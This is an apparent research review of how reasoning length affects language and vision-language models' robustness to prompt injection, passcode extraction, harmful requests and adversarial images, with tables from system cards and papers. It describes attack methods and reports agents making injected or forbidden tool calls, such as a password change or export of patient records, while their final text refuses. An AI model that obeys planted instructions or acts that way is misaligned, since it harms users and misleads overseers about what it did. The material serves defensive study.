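By 2026, some developers were publishing prompt-injection results for the same model with and without reasoning. These results give only two data points per model, rather than a curve like the one in the o1 study, but they involve stronger attacks and more realistic tasks.

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, and its July card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security company Gray Swan, plants instructions in material the model reads while working. It makes 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests use attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

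The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, without the extra filters that Anthropic adds in its products. The Opus 4.8 figures come from July and the others from September.

| Model and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 3.61% |
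| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Newer models only sometimes follow the o1 pattern. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often in five of the nine comparisons and more often in the other four. For Opus 4.8, they succeeded less than half as often in coding but nearly twice as often in the browser. Unclear rules don't explain the difference, because whether the model obeyed a planted instruction is about as clear-cut as the o1 math tasks.

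One possible explanation, based on the initial rise in the o1 results, is that a planted instruction in a browser may require several steps, and reasoning may help a model carry them out once it wrongly treats them as part of its task. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, and the published figures aren't enough to test it.

In coding, changing the attacker reversed the apparent effect of reasoning for both newer models. Under the standard attacker, reasoning seemed to help Opus 5 slightly and Sonnet 5 not at all. Under the stronger one, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, reasoning seemed to hurt Opus 5 and halve the number of successful attacks on Sonnet 5. The standard result for Sonnet 5 isn't strong evidence, because it compares only about 24 successes with 12, in 8,000 attempts each. But an evaluator who had run only the standard attack would have drawn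 the wrong conclusion about how reasoning affects either model under the stronger one.

Sonnet 5 gives the cleaner comparison in coding. In the September tests, safety filters could pass a request to an older model. They passed on none of Sonnet 5's requests, but Opus 4.8 answered 57% of those meant for Opus 5. Sonnet 5's result under the stronger attacker also resembles the human tests on o1-preview. Reasoning halved the share of successful attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with all 40 without reasoning. Reasoning made failing inputs harder to find in most scenarios, but it seems to have put them out of this attacker's reach in only a few.

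Gray Swan trained the standard attacker on these same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. The attacker is therefore well tuned to the task, but not to Sonnet 5 or to either of its two settings. An attacker trained against Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on might close some of the gap.

Labels in comparisons with and without reasoning can be wrong. The July card's coding and computer-use figures for Opus 5 "without thinking" came from runs with reasoning on, because the software enabled it by default. The computer-use figure was 0.39%, later corrected to 3.57%. The July browser results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are also nearly identical with and without reasoning. Anthropic's correction doesn't mention them, but according to the September card, users can't turn reasoning off in the product where the browser test runs, so those results may not show the effect of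 reasoning either. Fable 5.1 has no such comparison because its reasoning is always on.

Other evidence is more limited. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation and found that reasoning made a model substantially more robust, but warned that the benefit might not hold against attacks designed with the reasoning in mind.

OpenAI's recent reports don't isolate the effect of reasoning. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capability tests at the highest. The safety scores therefore understate the model's safety at higher settings if reasoning helps, and overstate it if reasoning hurts, as it seemed to for Opus 5 under the stronger attacker. The later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59%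 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI credits new training techniques, not longer reasoning.

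## Reasoning text and tool calls count as outputs too

An image classifier outputs a label, so evaluators score the label. A reasoning model outputs its reasoning as well as an answer, and an agent also outputs tool calls, which are text instructions that the surrounding software carries out, such as sending an email. Zaremba and colleagues mostly scored the final answer, but scoring another output can reverse the result for the same system.

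Suppose an attacker wants a secret from the prompt. Let A be the event that the answer contains it, and C the event that the reasoning does. An attacker who sees only answers succeeds with probability P(A), while one who sees the reasoning too succeeds with probability P(A or C), which is at least as large. More reasoning can lower P(A) while raising P(A or C).

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3 8B revealed protected personal records in 55% of its answers without reasoning. With reasoning, only 42% of its answers revealed them, but 65% of its replies did so in either the answer or the reasoning, so reasoning increased leaks overall.

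### Twelve open models on a forced budget

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, scored answers and reasoning separately for 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, which works like this:

1. Let the model reason, and count its tokens.
2. If it tries to stop before it reaches the budget, remove its end-of-reasoning marker and insert "Wait," so that it continues.
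3. When it reaches the budget, insert the marker and the words "Final Answer:" so that it has to answer immediately.

The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The injection test used 500 prompts, each with a task in one tagged block and data in another. The data contained an unrelated question that the model was supposed to ignore. In one prompt, the task was to explain a statute, and the data ended with a question about what a book is mainly made of, so a model failed if it answered "paper".

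The extraction test used 570 attempts to get a secret passcode out of a system prompt, for example by asking the model to convert its instructions to Python code. For harmful requests, Wu and colleagues used 450 prompts in 45 categories and had another language model judge whether the system refused.

The table shows the share of prompts on which the system did not fail as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The two right-hand columns give results for different models.

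| Test | Final answer | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Secret extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by about 60 points |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20 to 40 points |

The final-answer results resemble those for o1. Longer reasoning helped when the prompt specified which instructions to follow, but it didn't help with the harmful requests, which Wu and colleagues consider inherently ambiguous.

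Some of the rise may occur because a 100-token budget probably cuts off many chains of reasoning, and a larger budget lets more of them finish. The flat result for harmful requests also doesn't rule out a change between no reasoning and a little. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on, using 2,000 harmful requests. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

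Injection results also depend on the prompts. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference texts containing passages that merely resemble instructions. Reasoning made models of many sizes easier to distract. It helped only large mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token.

More importantly, the final-answer gains are not end-to-end results, because Wu and colleagues did not search for prompts that work against long reasoning. They took their attacks, which they call "straightforward", from existing datasets and ran the same prompts at every budget. The 75% and 80% are therefore upper bounds on robustness, and some of the rise could be search gap. A stricter test would resemble the one in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which trains a separate attacker against each model.

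The fall in the reasoning-text scores doesn't have this weakness, since a better attack could only lower them further.

### A small risk at every token

Wu and colleagues explain the fall with a simple probability argument. Let pᵢ be the chance that token i is the first bad one, given that none of the earlier tokens was bad. The chance of getting through L tokens without a bad one is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_L).

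If every pᵢ is at least p, this product is at most (1 − p)ᴸ, so

P(at least one bad token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

The probability that a chain contains a bad token can't fall as the chain gets longer, whatever the values of pᵢ, because later text doesn't erase earlier text. Under budget forcing, a long chain starts the same way as a short one. If the evaluator searches the reasoning for a forbidden string, a larger budget can therefore only lower the score, apart from sampling noise. The scoring rule guaranteed the direction of the fall in the extraction test, and the experiment showed how large it was.

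The bound needs the stronger assumption that the risk stays at or above p at every position, whatever the model has written so far. The tokens don't have to be independent. In practice the risk can drop as the model writes more. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of failing in its first 100 tokens and that chance halves with each further 100, the total chance of failure stays below 2% however long it reasons.

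The results for R1-Qwen-14B don't fit a constant risk either. A score of 90% at 100 tokens implies a risk of about 0.1% per token. At that rate, the score would be under 1% by 5,000 tokens. If the score at 16,000 tokens was just under 20%, the average risk over the whole chain was about 0.01% per token, a tenth of the early rate.

One reason is that models often repeat the sensitive material as soon as they start on the question. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 reasoning chains that contained private data and found that about three quarters of the leaks restated a single fact, such as the user's age.

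Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured leaks of personal data at several reasoning budgets. For most models, leakage jumped between no reasoning and 138 tokens, then leveled off. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose leakage rose gradually from almost zero at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035. The researchers attribute this gradual rise to the smaller budgets cutting responses short.

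Prompts also differ in their risk per token. The riskier ones tend to fail first, so the average risk among the rest falls even if each prompt's own risk is constant. The same happens with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. If attempts were independent, 40 of them would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time, but the actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

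### When a bad string in the reasoning matters

Wu and colleagues caution that whether a lower score on the reasoning text is a practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to control the answer or an action. If the model works out "paper" in its reasoning but then ignores the question, the attacker gains nothing. The fall from 90% to below 20%, the most dramatic result in the table, is therefore probably the least worrying. Some of the failures may also be accidental if the scoring is a plain word match, since a long chain of reasoning about accounting records could mention paper anyway.

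A leaked passcode is different, because an attacker who can read the reasoning has it as soon as the model writes it down. The same can happen with harmful requests. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused a request about getting around drug detection, but its reasoning had already outlined detailed ways to do it. Hiding the reasoning protects such material only as long as nobody extracts it.

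Green and colleagues found the same split with private user data. They used budget forcing on three models that had to decide which facts to share in a given situation. Raising the budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens made answers more private by 9.85 points on average, but the percentage of reasoning chains that used private data rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also withheld more facts that they should have shared, so some of the privacy gain may be general caution, much as some image defenses gained protection by giving up accuracy.

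Telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning didn't help much. Green and colleagues told models to use placeholders instead, but most of them used one in fewer than 1% of their reasoning chains. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* likewise found no significant reduction from such an instruction.

### Tool calls made while reasoning

If software executes a tool call while the model is still reasoning, further reasoning can't undo it. The cumulative-risk argument then applies to prompt injection too, even when nobody can read the reasoning.

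Wu and colleagues tested this with 750 prompts in which text returned by one tool tried to trigger a call to another. Their models had no built-in way to call tools while reasoning, so the prompt told them to write calls between special tags. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in its reasoning on every prompt when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but on only about 87% of prompts at 8,000 tokens. The perfect result at 100 tokens may only mean that the model had too little room to write a call. The test also leaves out calls in the final answer, so it doesn't measure the total risk. Wu and colleagues describe their setup as a stand-in for models with real tools.

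More reasoning can also lead to more actions. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on ordinary agent tasks at low and high reasoning budgets. Average tool calls per task rose from 12.5 to 18.1 for GPT-5.4 and from 5.9 to 11.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These tests involved no attacker, but each extra call could go wrong or bring in more untrusted text.

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that reason before acting in a simulated environment with services such as banking and email. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a harmful tool call containing the attacker's details, such as an account number. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

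| Agent and tasks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, four sets of tasks | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

Reasoning helped both Qwen models but hurt Nemotron and Gemini, so the rise in final-answer robustness that Wu and colleagues found doesn't carry over to every agent. These tests also used fixed attack templates.

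Jia and colleagues then asked when the outcome is settled. They replayed each run up to the moment the agent first read the injection, then reran the rest several times. They scored how much of the outcome was already fixed at that moment, from 0 if every task had the same chance of a successful attack to 1 if some tasks always ended in one and the others never did. Qwen3-8B scored 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so with reasoning, more of the outcome depended on what the agent happened to write next.

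The length of the reasoning doesn't explain this. On the banking tasks, three attack templates led to chains of similar length, with medians between 1,087 and 1,202 tokens, but reasoning lowered the score by 0.25 for one template and by 0.06 for another. The largest drop came from a template written to look like a message from the user. Jia and colleagues suggest that this template gives the agent two seemingly legitimate requests to weigh, though they didn't test this directly.

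The extra randomness from reasoning may help an attacker who can retry. A single try succeeds ten points less often with reasoning, but the share of tasks on which Qwen3-8B sometimes resisted and sometimes failed rose from 7% to 28%. If the model fails on those tasks about half the time, an attacker with four tries would succeed at least once on about 46% of all tasks, with or without reasoning.

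Scoring only the text can miss harmful actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models on requests for forbidden actions, such as exporting patient records. All six sometimes refused in their final text after attempting the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt included an instruction to check that an action was authorized.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models access to tools and posed requests that matched harmful ones the models had refused in ordinary chat. Between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Unlike the chat versions, they named specific tools to use, which may account for some of the difference. The lowest figure is also weak evidence of good judgment, because that model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests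 and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The reasoning can look harmless too. In one of Jia and colleagues' banking runs, the injection told the agent to change the account password. The first half of the agent's reasoning was about finding last month's bill and whether the user's message was unclear, with no mention of a password. The agent then changed the password and did so again in all four reruns from that point.

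## Reasoning helps more when the base model is already robust

On text attacks with clear rules, o1 failed less often the longer it reasoned, but on images the improvement was small. Zaremba and colleagues asked a version of o1 with vision to classify the images in Attack-Bard, a set of 200 that other researchers had perturbed in 2023 to fool Google's chatbot Bard. The perturbations change each pixel value by up to 16/255. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate was 46% with little reasoning and 39% at the highest level of compute shown, a difference of 14 images. Part of that difference may reflect better general accuracy, because longer reasoning also helped o1 on the unperturbed originals.

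The attack wasn't strong. Nobody had adapted the images to o1, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that they had fooled Bard's own image descriptions only 22% of the time. The strength of the attack therefore doesn't explain why reasoning helped so much less here than it did with text.

### The model has to be able to read the input

McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that extra inference compute adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH).

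They propose that extra compute helps a model follow an instruction, stated or implied, that would defeat the attack if followed, such as "ignore the text between these tags" or "don't let small perturbations change your answer." This works only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. A model that has trained on adversarial images, and has separately learned to follow instructions about ordinary ones, may be able to combine the two skills even if it has never seen a defensive instruction paired with an adversarial image.

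The structure of these models makes this plausible. In a typical vision-language model, an encoder e turns the image x into a list of vectors, and a language model receives those vectors along with the prompt. All the reasoning happens after the encoder, so if two images produce the same vectors, the model gives them the same distribution of answers, however long it reasons. An attacker who can make e(x + δ) match the vectors of a different object can therefore remove the evidence the reasoning needs, unless the prompt supplies it.

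McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with two models working in sequence. A vision-language model described each Attack-Bard image, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. One image showed an American coot, a black water bird. A model without adversarial training described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and, correctly, "American coot" with more. Over the whole set, more reasoning did not improve Claude's answers when the descriptions came from the model without adversarial training.

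### Three versions of LLaVA

The main experiments compare three versions of LLaVA, an open model that connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model.

- The ordinary version has had no adversarial training.
- FARE replaces the encoder with one that had a short round of adversarial fine-tuning, at a bound of 2/255. The fine-tuning teaches the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original.
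- Delta2 had adversarial training at 8/255 from the start. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained its encoder from scratch on attacked images from the web, then attacked the images again while the whole model learned to answer questions about them.

Their average scores under attack on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks are 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

Training also seems to depend on robust vision. When the Delta2 team applied only the second stage, to a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, they got "a completely crashed model". Two members of that team also worked on the RICH paper, but a separate group found the same thing. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) adversarially trained an ordinary LLaVA. Its captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under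 their strongest attack was zero. When they started from a robust encoder, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

### Repeating a defensive instruction

None of the three LLaVA models was trained to reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues added compute by lengthening the prompt. In one test, the model must give the shape of a soccer ball in one word, and PGD changes the image to make it answer "Cube". As a defense, the prompt includes an instruction to defer to the text that follows if the image conflicts with it. That text is "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", repeated up to five times.

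This is an end-to-end attack because PGD works on the full prompt with the instruction in place. The model also answers immediately, so the attacker can compute an exact gradient without sampling chains of reasoning, which wasn't possible with o1.

The table shows the average number of PGD steps before the model first gave the attacker's answer, over 12 cases (the color, shape and texture of objects in four images). Each attack ran for at most 100 steps.

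| Model and bound | No instruction | Text once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2, 16/255 | No success | No success | No success | No success |
| LLaVA, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, the instruction with five repetitions multiplied the number of steps by 2.5 for Delta2, 1.4 for FARE and 1.2 for LLaVA, so Delta2's larger gain is not just due to its higher starting point. FARE gained more steps at 16/255 than at 64/255, which the hypothesis also predicts, because a smaller perturbation keeps the attacked image closer to FARE's training data. The standard errors for FARE at 16/255 are about 7 steps, nearly as large as the gain of 8.4. However, a second experiment with a slightly different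 prompt and twice as many runs gave a larger increase, from 17.8 to 31.3 steps.

The results are better evidence about the instruction than about the amount of compute. Two thirds of Delta2's gain at 64/255 came with the first copy of the text. The next four copies added 12.4 steps, with standard errors of 8 to 10.

The text also contains the right answer, so a model that obeyed it perfectly could answer "round" without using the image, and changing the image would have no effect. The experiment therefore tests whether an attacker can use the image to make the model disobey the text, much like the tests with tagged text on o1. It doesn't show that more compute helps a model work out what an attacked image contains.

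Some of the gain may come simply from a longer prompt. In a smaller test on one image, McDonald and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens. The attack on Delta2 took 15.5 steps without them and between 18.0 and 37.5 with them, though the number didn't rise steadily. Random tokens contain no instructions, so following instructions can't explain this increase. LLaVA and FARE showed no such rise at 64/255.

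### An instruction that did not help the weak model

Another experiment used a photograph of baseball players with an insult and a refusal to answer written across it. The experimenters used PGD, with perturbations limited to 16/255, to try to make the model repeat that text. The defensive instruction was to describe only the parts of the image that weren't text. They started the model's reply with a correct description, so the model could comply just by stopping there.

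They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model gives the target text a lower probability.

| Model | Loss after 300 steps, no instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction did not help LLaVA and may have helped the attacker, though each result averages only two runs. Delta2's loss rose sharply, but it was already 12.4 without the instruction. At that loss, the target text has a probability of at most about 4 in a million, so the attack was failing either way. The higher loss shows that the instruction influenced Delta2 under attack, but not whether it removed any failing images.

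The effect also depended on the prepared reply. Without it, the instruction added no robustness to any of the models. With random tokens in its place, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. McDonald and colleagues think the correct description matters because it lets the model satisfy the request by ending its reply, which makes the attacker's continuation less likely.

Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other kinds of defensive wording, such as a warning that the image might be adversarial. Under a strong white-box attack on the image, this wording made little difference to ordinary models but gave robust ones some extra protection.

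### Chain of thought on Attack-Bard

McDonald and colleagues then returned to Attack-Bard to test the effect of written reasoning. Each model either answered directly or first described the image in a chain of thought, with up to 500 tokens in total. The three LLaVA versions chose from 30 labels, and two much larger models chose from 1,000.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
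|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

On attacked images, only the gains for FARE and Delta2 were statistically significant at the paper's chosen 0.01 level. This is limited evidence that reasoning helps more when the base model is robust, because LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points had a p-value of 0.04 and may not be smaller than Delta2's gain of 11. The 4.5-point difference between them is 9 images out of 200. Its standard error is about 5 points, estimated from the reported p-values by treating the two results as independent.

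Comparing each model's gains from reasoning on clean and attacked images supports the claim better. Reasoning helped all three non-robust models 4.5 to 6 points less on attacked images than on clean ones, while FARE and Delta2 kept their full gains. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, since the two largest models show the same drop as LLaVA.

Delta2 scored 62.0% on both clean and attacked images when it answered directly, so these perturbations apparently had almost no effect on it. Reasoning raised its accuracy on attacked images by 11 points, about the same as on clean images. Adversarial training had already made the model robust to the attack, and reasoning then improved classification as it normally does. This improvement is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that reasoning itself resists an attack.

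The same group tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length, and used budget forcing to control how long it reasoned. Longer reasoning made it significantly more accurate on attacked images only after they fine-tuned its image encoder with the FARE method. Given an image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned it 4 times, concluded that there was no snout and answered incorrectly.

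One result from the InternVL experiments fits the hypothesis less well. Encoders fine-tuned with smaller perturbations made the model more accurate on attacked images before any real reasoning, but the version trained at 4/255 then gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the available benefit. If so, a model's initial robustness doesn't always predict how much reasoning will add. Another explanation may be that training at 12/255 better matches an attack at 16/255. The hypothesis doesn't include a way to measure how well training data "reflect" an attack, so it is hard to predict which model should gain more.

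Other forms of added computation can behave differently. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that visual chain-of-thought reasoning improved accuracy but made models more sensitive to perturbed images. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image had the opposite pattern to RICH. It raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to roughly those of robust models, but helped a robust model much less. The gain survived an attack that averaged over the noise, but they write that it did not survive a fully adaptive white-box attack. Much of ordinary LLaVA's gain was therefore probably search gap.

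### Whether more steps mean a larger margin

The rise from 25.4 to 63.2 PGD steps for Delta2 is the clearest support for the hypothesis. The instruction may have moved the nearest failing image farther away, or PGD may have taken longer to find one at the same distance.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) used step counts as a stand-in for distance, to decide which training images lay close to a decision boundary. Step counts do carry some information. When Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing, an ordinarily trained network usually failed after the first step, while adversarially trained ones often lasted much longer.

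But a step count also depends on the attack. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows an image on which PGD stalled after about 14 steps and still hadn't succeeded after 50. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at step 15, though the image's margin was the same. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) notes that two images at the same distance from a boundary can also need different numbers of steps, because the attack's path can curve.

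In the RICH experiments, the number of steps is an especially poor measure of distance because of the settings used. PGD used a step size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 64/255 is about 0.25, so three steps in the same direction take a pixel value to the edge of the allowed range. On the rescaled values that CLIP encoders normally receive, it would take about ten. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports other experiments in which 87% of pixels had reached the edge after seven steps. So during most of Delta2's 63 steps, PGD was probably rearranging changes within the same ε-ball. The image it finally found may be no farther from the original than one it could have reached by step 10.

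A larger margin could still explain the higher count, because it would usually leave fewer failing images inside the ball, and those would take longer to find. A rougher loss would also slow the search.

The attacked images are also evidence for a larger margin. Successful attacks on ordinary LLaVA look like noise and leave the ball round. On Delta2, PGD had to make the ball look visibly like a cube, and the cube was more convincing when the defensive instruction was added. If faint noise could still fool Delta2, we might expect PGD to find it, as it did with LLaVA. The instruction seems to have removed some of the easier ways to fool the model.

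This evidence is limited because PGD returns only one failing image per run, and others may exist that look like noise. Recognizable perturbations had already proved misleading for the multi-resolution ensemble from *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Stanislav Fort worked on both papers. A bound of 64/255 also lets each pixel value change by a quarter of its full range, which is enough to redraw parts of a picture.

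Tests on the Attack-Bard images can't settle the question because the images are fixed, and no one searched for new ones that would fool FARE, Delta2 or InternVL while the models were reasoning.

A more direct test would measure distance by finding the smallest ε at which a strong attack succeeds for each number of repetitions. An evaluator could raise ε gradually, using long runs, many restarts and more than one optimizer. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) estimated distances this way, running PGD at nine values of ε. If the smallest successful ε grew with the number of repetitions, the margin probably grew too. If it stayed the same while the step count rose, the instruction only slowed the search. Because the smallest ε found is only an upper bound on the margin, this comparison requires an attack that works about equally well on every prompt.

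A check that needs less compute would start the attack on the five-repetition prompt from an image that already fools the model without the instruction. If a few more steps fooled it again within the same bound, most of the extra steps in the original experiment were spent on search. For models that reason, the attack would also have to include the reasoning, which is difficult because the chains are sampled.

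McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly smaller models, and they suggest adversarially training frontier models to see whether the pattern holds. They also cite Wu and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning can add risk when outsiders can read it or the model acts on its own. Repeating text in the prompt avoids that problem because the model writes nothing extra. McDonald and colleagues don't recommend adversarial training for every model, since it can reduce accuracy on ordinary data, and they see it as most relevant to security applications. With reasoning, ordinary LLaVA labeled 82.0% of the clean images correctly, and Delta2 labeled 72.5% correctly.
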